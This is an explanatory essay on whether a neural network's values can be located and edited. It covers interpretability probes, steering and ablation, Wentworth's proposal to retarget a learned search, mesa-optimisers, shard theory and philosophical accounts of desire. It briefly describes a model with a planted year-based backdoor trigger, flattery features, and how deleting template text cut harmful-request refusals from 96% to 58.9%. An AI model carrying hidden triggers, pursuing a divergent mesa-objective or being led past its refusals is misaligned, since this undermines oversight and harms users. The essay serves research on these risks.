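# Can a Neural Network's Learned Values Be Located and Separated from the Rest of It?

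## What it would mean for a value to have a place in a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by an automatic training procedure, and only in small part from rules written by a programmer. The networks behind today's chat assistants learn first from a very large body of text and then from further training on how to respond to users. The resulting model can translate, write code and explain chemistry. It also favours some kinds of conduct over others. For example, it may decline to help with a burglary, flatter its user or admit a mistake. People often call these tendencies the model's values.

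Engineers design a neural network's layout but don't choose the numbers inside it one by one, so it is an open question whether its values are located in any particular part of it, and if so, where. If they are, engineers could inspect that part, correct it or protect it from tampering. Otherwise, they would have to rely mostly on the model's behaviour. Most of the relevant research is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, and uses small and mid-sized models whose weights are public.

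### Architecture, weights and activations

A network's architecture is the number of layers it has, how they connect, and what operation each one performs. Designers choose it before training starts. The weights are the numbers in those operations that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change when the input does.

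Nearly all the evidence about values in networks concerns the transformer, the dominant architecture for language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. For a transformer with two layers, the stream at the end is simply a sum:

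stream = starting values + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the general form, which leaves out a rescaling step between layers.

The attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) terms come from attention heads and MLP neurons. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes how much each earlier token bears on the current one, takes a weighted mix of what their streams hold, and writes the result to the current token's stream. An MLP neuron works on one token at a time. It computes a single number from the stream, multiplies a fixed list of weights by that number and adds the product to the stream, as *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out. A researcher can therefore subtract the term that one head or neuron contributed and let the rest of the computation continue. This doesn't guarantee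 that the parts have separate jobs, because every later layer takes the whole sum as input.

A "part" of a network can be a component, a direction (one line through the space of activations) or a subspace (a set of several dimensions). A single head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to different subspaces of the same residual stream and never interact. Elhage and colleagues developed this account using toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Researchers disagree about whether large networks divide their functions by neuron, by subspace or hardly at all.

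### Value, disposition, belief and capability

Suppose a user has lost the key to a garden shed and asks a chat model how to open the lock without it. The model declines. At least three things could explain the refusal.

The model may have the instructions in its weights and interpret the request correctly, but refuse because it has a standing tendency not to explain how to get past locks. It may have no usable information about locks, whatever its tendencies. Or it may misinterpret the request as one about breaking into someone else's house, and refuse for that reason.

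All three models have the same disposition towards this request, because a disposition is what a model would do under given conditions, whether or not they arise. A value is a standing tendency to favour some outcomes or kinds of conduct over others across many situations, and only the unwilling model declines because of a value directed at the request itself. The ignorant model lacks a capability, which is something a model can do when conditions are right. The third model has a false belief, where a belief is an internal state that represents how things are and that the rest of the computation relies on. This model may well have a good value, such as a tendency not to help burglars, and apply it to a situation it has misunderstood.

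Changing one thing at a time tells the cases apart. If the user pastes in a locksmith's manual and the model now helps, it had lacked a capability. If the user explains about the shed and the model now helps, it had misread the request. If the model declines after both, and also declines to explain how to open a padlock whose code has been forgotten, the evidence points to a value.

The text of a refusal is a poor guide to its cause. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories, some about what a model should not do and others about what it cannot do, and notes that earlier taxonomies often covered only the "should not" side. The categories apply to a model's output, so they record the reason a refusal gives, which may differ from its cause. Among people, an excuse based on inability, an outside constraint or a norm also determines who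 is blamed, as *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) points out.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three open chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the fixed template text that follows every request clustered by whether the model would refuse. Deleting that template text reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

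They then separated the signals for harmfulness and refusal. After a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction shifted the answer towards "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No".

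The harmfulness signal looks like a belief about the request, and the refusal signal looks like a decision about what to do. Neither is a value. If these models have a value here, it is the standing tendency to go from "harmful" to "refuse", whether the request involves burglary, poison or fraud. This tendency persists between inputs, so it must depend on the weights. The philosopher David Chalmers makes roughly the same distinction, placing active attitudes in a network's activations and standing ones in its weights. An experiment on activations therefore shows a value only as it operates on the inputs the experimenter tried.

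### Two questions in one

"Are a model's values separable?" can mean two things, and the answers can differ.

One reading of the question is whether the same architecture could hold different values. In the plain sense, it clearly could. Developers routinely take a network trained on general text and train it further, which changes the weights but not the architecture, and Barez and colleagues note that troubling tendencies such as flattery often arise at this stage. It remains an open question whether some architectures make some values easier to learn than others.

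The other reading concerns whether someone can remove or change a trained network's values without affecting the rest of what it has learned, such as grammar, chemistry and planning. Answering yes to the question about architecture doesn't settle this, because the same architecture could hold many different sets of values, each spread across all the weights of its own network.

The second reading needs two terms, localisation and separability. Localisation means showing that a function depends on an identified part of the network much more than on the rest. Separability also requires that someone can remove or change that part while other functions stay intact.

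### Five grades of localisation

"World model" was once as loose a phrase as "the model's values" is now. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, replaced it with conditions on a network's insides that an experimenter can check. They did not rest the definition on performance, because a lookup table can predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe and contain nothing worth calling a model of the game. The claim that a value has a place in a network can be taken apart in the same spirit. It can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

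1. Reading: an observer can tell from the part whether the value is at work.
2. Steering: changing the activations in the part makes the model act more, or less, in line with the value.
3. Removal: taking the part out ends the tendency and leaves other abilities intact.
4. Transplant: moving the part into another network brings the value along.
5. Replacement: writing a different value into the part makes the same network pursue the new one with its old skill.

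An invented case shows the gaps between them. A small model recommends dinners, and whatever users ask for, it leans towards dishes without meat.

Reading requires a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations, here whether the dish will be meatless. A probe can succeed by detecting a trace that the word "lentils" in the user's message may leave in the stream, even if no later layer uses that trace. Li and colleagues therefore require that the same simple kind of classifier fail on the raw input. A complicated probe can also compute the property by itself, so careful researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes on random activations.

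A probe can succeed so easily that its success is little evidence of where a value is located. Barez and colleagues describe a probe on a model with a planted trigger, which behaved normally unless the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe identified the triggered cases almost perfectly (a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance), probably because the activations for triggered and normal cases were so far apart that many different directions would have separated them.

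To steer the model, an experimenter replaces its activations h with h + αv while it runs, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples that show the behaviour minus the average on examples that do not. If the recommendations shift, the direction influences them, but the lean may still come from somewhere else. For example, adding a strong "spinach" direction will produce meatless dinners even in a model that has no preference, and deleting that direction from the dinner model could leave its lean unchanged.

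Experimenters remove a part by ablation, either setting a component's output to zero or to an average value, or subtracting from the activations whatever lies along a direction. If the lean disappears, the part was necessary for it. If the lean survives, the result is ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a second pathway may carry the same information.

The harder half of the test is showing that ablation leaves other behaviours intact. The survey defines specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If ablation lowers the dinner model's lean by 0.6, its knowledge of recipes by 0.1, and its arithmetic and spelling by 0.05 each, specificity is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The score depends heavily on the choice of controls, and leaving out recipes would raise it to 0.86.

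Even a clean result of this kind might arise only because the lean is a fragile habit that any damage would upset, while recipe knowledge is robust. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs only function A and damage to part B impairs only function B. If ablating one set of heads ends the lean but spares recipe knowledge, and ablating another set does the reverse, fragility cannot explain both results.

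A part can pass the removal test and still not work elsewhere, because it may be necessary for a behavior but not sufficient to produce it. The best-understood example, the induction head, does not involve values. It helps a model continue a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, it attends to the token that followed the earlier B and predicts C. Removing induction heads damages this ability in small models, but an induction head cannot find C without another head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the position after it.

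Transplants between networks are also difficult because the residual stream has no built-in axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two networks from separate training runs may therefore write the same information along different directions, and a part from one may produce noise in the other. A transplant is a fairer test between two versions of the same parent network.

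Suppose the transplant works, and the second model also starts to recommend meatless dinners. The transplanted part may still hold only a list of meatless dishes and a tendency to recommend each one. In that case, someone who wanted the model to favour cheap dinners instead would have no setting to change, because the preference is not stored separately from the knowledge of which dishes satisfy it. Replacing the value requires something more like a slot that can hold either "cheap" or "meatless", while the rest of the model works out which dinners to recommend. The proposal to retarget a network's internal planning relies on such a slot.

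The order runs from least to most demanding of the network, but a later item does not strictly imply the earlier ones. For instance, a part might be removable even though no one finds a way to steer with it.

### Three positions

Some researchers expect trained networks to keep their values in a separable part that people could find and, in the most ambitious version of this view, rewrite. Others hold that values are spread through the network and show only in behaviour. They can accept that probes detect values and that steering shifts them, and still deny that there is a separate part to remove or replace. A third group leaves open what ordinary training produces and proposes designing networks with a separate module for values.

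## The case that values are a separable part of the network

Aligning an AI system means getting it to aim at what its developers or users intend. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argued in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that engineers with good enough interpretability tools could do this directly, by changing one setting inside a trained network, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search". This is a claim about replacement, the most demanding of the five grades of localisation.

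The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable systems learn a general-purpose search, an internal process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it.
2. They also learn concepts close to what people want them to aim at, such as "what the user intends".
3. So someone who could read and edit the network could find the search, find the concept, and make the concept the goal of the search.

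A satellite navigation system works this way. When the driver enters a new address, the map and the route-finding stay the same. On this picture, a value is a concept that occupies the network's goal input. A network could have the concept of a cheap dinner but start to favour cheap dinners only once that concept occupies the goal input.

Wentworth himself noted that engineers would probably have to repeat the edit throughout training, so that the network never became capable while aimed at the wrong goal. They would still have to choose the goal. He didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

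### Why training might produce a search

The premise about search comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Useful behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because the search was done by the person who designed it.

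Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on the developers' objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and call its internal objective the mesa-objective. Developers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, so the two can differ. For example, if training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red, the agent may learn to search for doors or for red things. Nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door. Wentworth's method would remove this uncertainty, because an engineer would write the objective into the network.

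Hubinger and colleagues expect varied environments to favour search over a stock of ready-made rules. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses, but then it has to divide them among the N different situations that the network will meet. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits of its own every time the network runs. The best x gives each situation the largest total:

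x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training to build. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while putting all the training into search gives each one only 20. With 100 situations, tuning gives each one 10 bits and search still gives 20, because the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation comes up. With these numbers, search gives more than tuning once there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, and that a search takes about the same amount of training to build however varied the environment is.

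They also argue from compression. Recording the route through one maze with ten thousand left-or-right turns takes ten thousand bits, but a procedure for solving any maze fits in a few lines of code. If training favours short programs, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze.

Neither argument shows that real networks search. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical considerations rather than examples. They also noted that training might miss a search algorithm that would work well, because training improves a network in small steps and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none.

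Even a network that does search may not have a goal that can be swapped, since its one objective could affect every step. Wentworth addressed this in a follow-up essay, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The same procedure can solve them all only if the destination is an input. A network with "Seattle" built into its search would need a separate procedure for each leg. So he expects any pressure towards compact networks to favour a search that accepts many goals.

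### What a search costs

A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and any search has to fit within it. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, concluded that gradient descent, which trains nearly all networks, won't favour inner search because search uses too much computation and memory. Hubinger and colleagues had already agreed in part. They expected a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance, but a penalty on program length to favour search.

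How strongly training favours compact programs is in dispute. Wentworth reasoned that a policy which needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more of the possible settings implement it and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov objected in the comments that training penalises large weights, which is not the same as penalising long programs. He added that if so many weights were free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance drops sharply after about a factor of two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answered that a factor of two was already a lot of freedom, and that small weights and simple programs might be roughly equivalent. Nobody settled the point, though Vendrov said Wentworth's essay had moved him substantially towards expecting some form of inner search.

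He also noted that the argument from smaller problems applies best to recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly. A transformer passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights, so it can't easily call one procedure many times within a pass. Many current chat models regain some of this ability by writing out long chains of reasoning, in which each token becomes input for the next pass, so part of any search would happen in the text.

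The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in the comments on Wentworth's original proposal that a model with only 10^15 operations to work with can't consider 10^100 plans and choose the best. It might consider ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans. Singling out one plan in 10^100 takes about 332 bits, or halvings of the set of possible plans. Choosing the best of a million provides about 20 of them, so whatever proposes the million plans has to provide the other 312.

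A network's values may affect which options it generates as well as which one it picks. Suppose the dinner model that leans towards meatless dishes drafts ten dishes and then picks one. If the lean makes all ten drafts meatless, an engineer who rewrites the picking step to favour cheap food will still get a meatless dinner, the cheapest of the ten.

Wentworth replied that this picture of search is too crude. Someone with a full calendar and a dozen shops within reach plans a grocery trip by first finding a free hour, because free time is scarcer than shops, and then picking a shop close to where they will be. If frozen food is on the list, the free hour has to come just before going home. Each step rules out a large share of the possible plans without examining them, so the person doesn't need to list complete trips and compare them. Researchers call a rule of thumb about which options to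 consider first a heuristic.

Shah thought the proposal's weak point was that efficient searches use heuristics. He said a good heuristic is very specific to its setting and goal, so an engineer who changed the goal would also have to change the heuristic, with no obvious way to do so.

### A maze and a chess engine

Wentworth answered that a system can derive heuristics by relaxing constraints. It ignores most of a hard problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the hard one. In a maze, for example, the shortest route if you ignore the walls is a straight line, so the system can use straight-line distance to the exit as a guide.

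A* is a standard path-finding algorithm that uses such a guide. For each point it has reached, it adds the distance travelled so far to the estimated distance remaining, then explores from the point with the lowest total. Suppose the entrance is at (0, 0) and the exit is at (30, 40), measured in metres. One corridor has led 25 metres to (15, 20), and another has led 25 metres to (−15, −20). The straight-line distances to the exit are 25 and 75 metres, so the totals are 50 and 100, and A* continues down the first corridor.

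If the exit moves to (−30, −40), the remaining distances become 75 and 25, the totals swap, and A* continues down the other corridor. The heuristic doesn't need to change, because its formula takes the destination as an input. Walls can only make a route longer, so the estimate is never too high, and A* still finds the shortest path.

Wentworth generalised from cases like this. In his view, heuristics depend heavily on the environment but little on the goal, because all goals pursued in one environment face the same constraints. For example, a person short of time benefits from finding a free slot first, whether they are planning a holiday, a workout or a meeting. Straight-line distance is a poor guide in some mazes, but in mazes where it works, it tends to work for many destinations.

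Another commenter on the proposal gave an opposing example. Stockfish, a strong chess program, combines a search through possible moves with specialised aids that exist only to help it win. These include a function that estimates whether a move is likely to lead to victory and an endgame table, which lists the outcome under perfect play for positions with few pieces left. The commenter imagined telling Stockfish to maximise its pawns instead. The search would still run, but the aids would be useless.

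When an endgame table marks a king and one pawn against a lone king as won, the win comes from moving the pawn to the far end of the board and promoting it, usually to a queen. Promotion removes the pawn, so every step towards that win is a step towards having no pawns. The engine would therefore need a new table computed from scratch.

In the maze, the destination is one of the numbers that go into the formula. In the chess engine, the idea of winning shaped every entry in the table, so there is no single number to change. A network trained in one maze with one exit could resemble the chess engine more than A*. It might learn which way to turn at each junction, which is faster than any search but wouldn't help it reach another exit. Shah similarly saw no reason why training wouldn't fill a network's search with shortcuts for its goal if the search only ever had one goal to serve.

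The commenter with the chess example also thought that specialised methods are faster by very large factors. His example was sorting. Shuffling ten names until they are in order takes about 3.6 million tries on average, while a standard algorithm needs a few dozen comparisons. If giving up specialised heuristics slows a system that much, a retargeted system would lose badly to an unaltered one. Wentworth accepted that most training tasks reward specialised methods, but he was concerned with generally intelligent systems, which must handle many tasks. Another participant doubted that competition would be fierce enough for the lost efficiency to matter much.

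General chat models handle a very wide range of requests, which favours Wentworth's side. But a wide range of requests is not quite the same as a wide range of goals, because a model could make plans for thousands of different users that all lean towards pleasing the person who asked.

### Which search to redirect

Shah distinguished two kinds of system that Wentworth might have in mind. In the first, the whole network is a search with a single built-in objective. In the second, search is a subroutine, and another part of the network determines what it is used for. Wentworth meant roughly the second.

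Shah then asked what retargeting would change in such a system. Some part of the network sets, moment by moment, what the search should look for. He wondered why, if engineers could replace that part with a fixed concept without crippling the system, training hadn't done the same with the concept of reward.

Wentworth replied that an engineer should change the goal only in the search's "outermost call". In the drive to Seattle, the outermost call is "get to Seattle", and the system calls the same search again for "get to Sacramento" and "find a petrol station". Overwriting the goal in every call would wreck the plan, because the step meant to find petrol would look for something else. Some calls may also work out facts, and those should return the true answer rather than the one that best suits the new goal. If the engineer replaces only "get to Seattle", the smaller searches adjust to serve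 the new destination.

Shah accepted that a learned program could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he expected real systems to be much more tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. By this point the disagreement was mostly about whether training produces such networks.

They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted that this would be easy, even for someone who could fully read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it basically possible, since people already take on almost arbitrary tasks. His example was a man whose duties ranged from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to moderating online debates. But he also thought that most people act out of habit most of the time, and that a person with one target wired in would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal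 human.

That concession allows for a network with a cleanly separable search but no separable values. A person's goals at work come partly from an employer, partly from habits, and partly from what seems decent in the circumstances. If the outermost call in a network gets its goal from a similar mixture, the goal slot holds only the current goal. An engineer could overwrite that goal, but the values that produced it would be spread across everything that contributed to the mixture.

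The premise about search supports Wentworth's argument only if ordinary training leaves the network with a goal input that engineers can find and rewrite while preserving most of the skill. Evidence of planning isn't enough, because Stockfish plans. Those on Shah's side need to show that the skill is tied to the trained goal. For example, the retargeted network might do much worse than one trained for the new goal from the start, or it might keep drafting plans that serve the old goal, whatever the final choice favours. Researchers have since looked for goals inside trained agents and tried to change them. They also have trouble defining search, because, as *Searching for Search* notes, it isn't clear what counts as search beyond the familiar algorithms.

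### Finding the right concept

Even if a network has a search with a goal input, someone still has to write the right goal into it. The proposal assumes that the network already contains a suitable concept. This assumption rests on what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learning systems should arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, he argues that this is because distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary quantities, and noise wipes out the rest. For example, almost any planner, human or not, that is routing a road around a tree needs to know where the tree is and how wide it is, but not how its cells are arranged.

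A concept such as "tree" is an easy case. Wentworth guessed that engineers could express "user intention" or "human mimicry" in a network's concepts more easily than "human values". He also expected them to build the target out of the network's concepts more than pick out a ready-made one. For example, a network without a concept of "suitable for a diabetic" might still have "sugar", "starch" and "portion size", which an engineer could combine into a target. The goal would then lack anything the engineer left out, such as how the dish affects a particular medicine.

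Near-duplicate concepts are harder to deal with. Suppose an engineer wants the dinner model to aim at the user's health. The network may have separate concepts for dishes that are good for people, dishes that people call healthy, and dishes that a dietitian would approve of. The three agree on almost all ordinary recipes, so a probe trained on those recipes could pick out any of them. A search would find dishes on which they differ. If its target were "people call this healthy", it would favour dishes with the best reputation, deserved or not, and a more powerful search would find larger gaps between reputation and effect on health.

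A concept can also change after the engineer has found it. Suppose the network's concept of "fish" includes whales when someone writes "protect fish" into its goal. If further learning removed whales from the concept, the goal would no longer cover them, even though no one had edited it. Wentworth wanted the system to be competent enough to handle such shifts well, since otherwise the target might stop working.

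Shah raised a related worry, that it wasn't clear where concepts were located in the structure he and Wentworth had been discussing. A direction that is active when a text mentions health works as a detector, but a search needs something that can score plans nobody has carried out yet, in a form its goal input accepts. The two may be different, just as the signals for harmfulness and refusal were in the models Zhao and colleagues studied.

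The proposal also gets little from tools that only partly work, because retargeting requires finding both the search and the concept and telling which is which. Shah preferred methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, partly because such methods can still benefit from imperfect tools. A debater that could show only which of its opponent's neurons were active might still reveal that the opponent was processing information about making pathogens. One commenter suggested using the same tools in a less demanding way, by reading the goal of the search and, if it is wrong, retraining the network until a better goal appears.

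Supporters of the premise about concepts must show that a located concept scores plans correctly beyond the cases used to identify it, including the strange plans that a strong search would find. Critics can grant that the network contains the right concept, and their objection still holds if the network has several concepts that agree on every case the engineer checked.

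## The case that values are spread through the network and show only in behaviour

Wentworth accepted that most people act out of habit most of the time, with no single target behind everything they do. Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, treats something like this as the normal case. They describe a person's values as many separate influences on decisions, each triggered by particular situations, with no one place that holds the goal.

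Some philosophers go further and hold that to have a desire is to behave in a certain pattern. If so, a desire isn't the kind of thing that could be found inside a brain or a network. Experiments could refute shard theory, because it is about how learning builds a decision-maker, but they couldn't refute this philosophical view as directly, because it is about what it means to have a desire.

### Many influences instead of one goal

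*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight activates the brain's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence a shard.

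Reinforcement learning trains a network by strengthening whatever computations came before a reward. The network doesn't have to represent the reward or aim at it.

Suppose the dinner model has learned four influences from users' ratings. A standing habit adds 1 point to roast lamb, a mention of guests adds 4 to lamb, and mentions of a doctor and of money each add 3 to lentil soup. The model recommends the dish with more points. If the user mentions none of these things, it recommends lamb. If the user mentions a doctor, it recommends lentil soup, by 3 points to 1. If the user also mentions guests, it recommends lamb, by 5 to 3, and if the user mentions money as well, it recommends lentil soup, by 6 to 5.

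Suppose a model recommends meatless food both to users who mention doctors and to users who mention money, but a separate learned influence produces each response. Someone who saw mostly these requests would conclude that the model values meatless food, though it has no such goal for an engineer to overwrite. If the engineer deleted the influence that responds to doctors, the model would still recommend lentil soup to users who mention money.

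Adding up points is a simplification. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Shard Theory*, shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough that researchers could model them as negotiating with one another. Shard theorists disagree about how sharp the boundaries between shards are. In one version of the theory, a shard is only a dense region in a continuous spread of possible inner agents, each with slightly different values.

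A shard could still have a location. Each of the dinner model's influences could sit in a few attention heads, where someone could find and remove it. Shard theory conflicts with the claim that a network has one goal input, so it mainly counts against Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search.

Shard theory also has gaps. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares it with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it neglects top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, a person persuaded by an argument against eating meat may avoid it in restaurants they have never visited, where no reward has shaped their habits. Another forum essay, *Broad Picture of Human Values*, tries to combine shards with a single utility function (a ranking of outcomes) that all humans share and that stays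 stable while their behaviour changes. If that can be done, someone whose behaviour shows many shards could still have a common goal behind them.

Pope and Turner started from neuroscience, and the forum's entry applies shard theory mainly to reinforcement learning agents. Chat models learn mostly by predicting text, so applying the theory to them requires further argument. Separately, shard theorists expect values to depend much less on architecture than on training.

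### Desire as a pattern of conduct

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman named Nora who desires tea. She typically makes herself a cup, feels the urge for one if she can't have it right away, and finds her thoughts returning to it. On a dispositional account, her desire is this set of tendencies. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version that includes tendencies to feel and think as well as to act. Older versions counted only outward behaviour, so they couldn't easily describe a person who hides what they want.

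The philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of belief in *True Believers* (1981). One treats having a belief like having a virus, an objective fact about the inside of the body that an observer can often guess from outside. The other treats it like having style, which people often agree that someone has, although a surgeon could not find it in the body.

Dennett held that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, but that only an observer who uses a certain method of prediction can detect the belief. He called this method the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and goals it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. For example, if Jay wants to avoid Sally and hears that she'll be at a party, he'll probably stay at home. If this method reliably predicts what a system does, the system has beliefs and desires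 in the only sense Dennett recognises. If two very different interpretations predicted its behaviour equally well, there would be no deeper fact about which was correct.

Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but has no idea of belief or desire. The Martian could predict each event but would miss patterns that persist through large changes in the physical details. Similarly, suppose two models that recommend dinners start training from different random weights and both end up favouring meatless dishes. Their weights might have little in common, but Dennett would identify the preference with the pattern their behaviour shares.

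Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Dennett, gave a reason to expect that no single mechanism corresponds to a goal. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells. He thought it wasn't credible that physiologists would find anything that united these behaviours and set them apart from everything else the animal did. If so, the behaviours can be grouped by their shared goal of getting food, but not by any description of the mechanism.

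For networks, the claim that values show only in behaviour is partly empirical, and it doesn't always hold. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction that is closer to a belief than to a goal, but it shows that training can give very different inputs a common internal signal.

Even if a desire is a disposition, it may have a local cause. A glass is fragile because of its whole structure, so nobody looks for the part that contains the fragility. A car's tendency to drift to the left is also a disposition, but its cause may be one soft tyre. A mechanic can pump up the tyre without believing that the tyre *is* the tendency. Owens (2014) argues that someone who attributes a disposition isn't picking out an internal state at all, though the attribution can still explain what happened. The mechanic could agree and still look for the soft tyre. So the philosophical accounts of desire don't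 imply that ablation experiments will fail, and the experiments could succeed without showing that the accounts are wrong.

### Reading attitudes from the mechanism

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis disagreed about what evidence an interpreter could use to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson wanted to use behaviour alone, while Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the stranger. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that programmes limited to behaviour have since fallen out of favour, and he proposes a version of Lewis's project for AI. His interpreter would work out what a network believes and wants from its structure, weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. This kind of information is much easier to get about a network than about a brain.

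The word "propositional" refers to complete thoughts such as "it is hot outside". A person can take different attitudes to the same thought, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or merely supposing it. Chalmers argues that safety work needs to identify both the thought and the attitude. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A network that believes an earthquake has happened is also very different from one whose goal is to cause an earthquake.

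Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, in which a second system records the most important attitudes of the first over time. In his example, the log of a chess program might show the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log wouldn't require a separate part for goals. He says that a system can have beliefs and desires without being built around them, so its goals could be readable even if there were no such part to remove or replace.

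He expects researchers to identify attitudes using two principles. Under an information principle, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. If a neuron fires when the model sees a cat, that is evidence that the neuron represents cats. Under a use principle, what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do. If strengthening a direction makes a model talk about cats or look for them, that is also evidence that the direction represents cats. Researchers apply the first principle when they train a probe and the second when they steer a model.

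Methods for locating states inside a network work best on states that resemble beliefs. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to identify which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations representing a black tile on e4 to represent a white one, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile.

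Goals are harder to probe for than board positions. To train a probe for "black tile on e4", a researcher needs many positions labelled by whether e4 has a black tile, and can read those labels off the board. A probe for "wants a meatless dinner" would need cases labelled by what the model wants. The researcher can't read those labels off the menu, because a person can want a meatless dinner most when none is on offer. In early 2025, Chalmers thought it wasn't obvious how to extend probes to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

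He was also cautious about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe a model's activations as a few active features from a very long list. One trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with only around 100 active at a time. One of these features was active when the model was being sycophantic, or flattering the user. But a person can flatter without having a concept of flattery, so the feature might mark a habit, and it would take more evidence to show that the model had the goal of being sycophantic. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't reliably settle the question either, because the reasons it gives can differ from what determined its answer.

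If the labels for a goal probe come from the model's choices, the probe will inherit whatever is uncertain about reading goals from behaviour.

### Opposite goals, the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this uncertainty is severe. They were writing about how a machine could learn what humans want, but the core of their argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, a complete specification of what the agent does in every situation:

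p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only π and has to work out the other two. Suppose the dinner model chooses between lentils and beef and always recommends lentils. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

| Account | Reward for lentils | Reward for beef | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants meatless food and chooses well | +1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward | Lentils |
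| Wants meat and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | +1 | Picks the lowest reward | Lentils |
| Wants nothing and acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Picks lentils whatever the rewards are | Lentils |

More observations wouldn't help. Even with a thousand dishes on the menu, someone could reverse the sign of every reward and swap "highest" for "lowest" without changing the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

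The difference matters to anyone who acts on the conclusion. Suppose a helper has to pick dinner for an agent that always ends up with lentils, and doesn't know whether lentils are worth +1 and beef −1 or the other way round. Picking the wrong dish loses 2 points compared with picking the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average, and no other strategy has a lower expected loss in the worst case. The general result, from earlier work, is that for any policy there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy.

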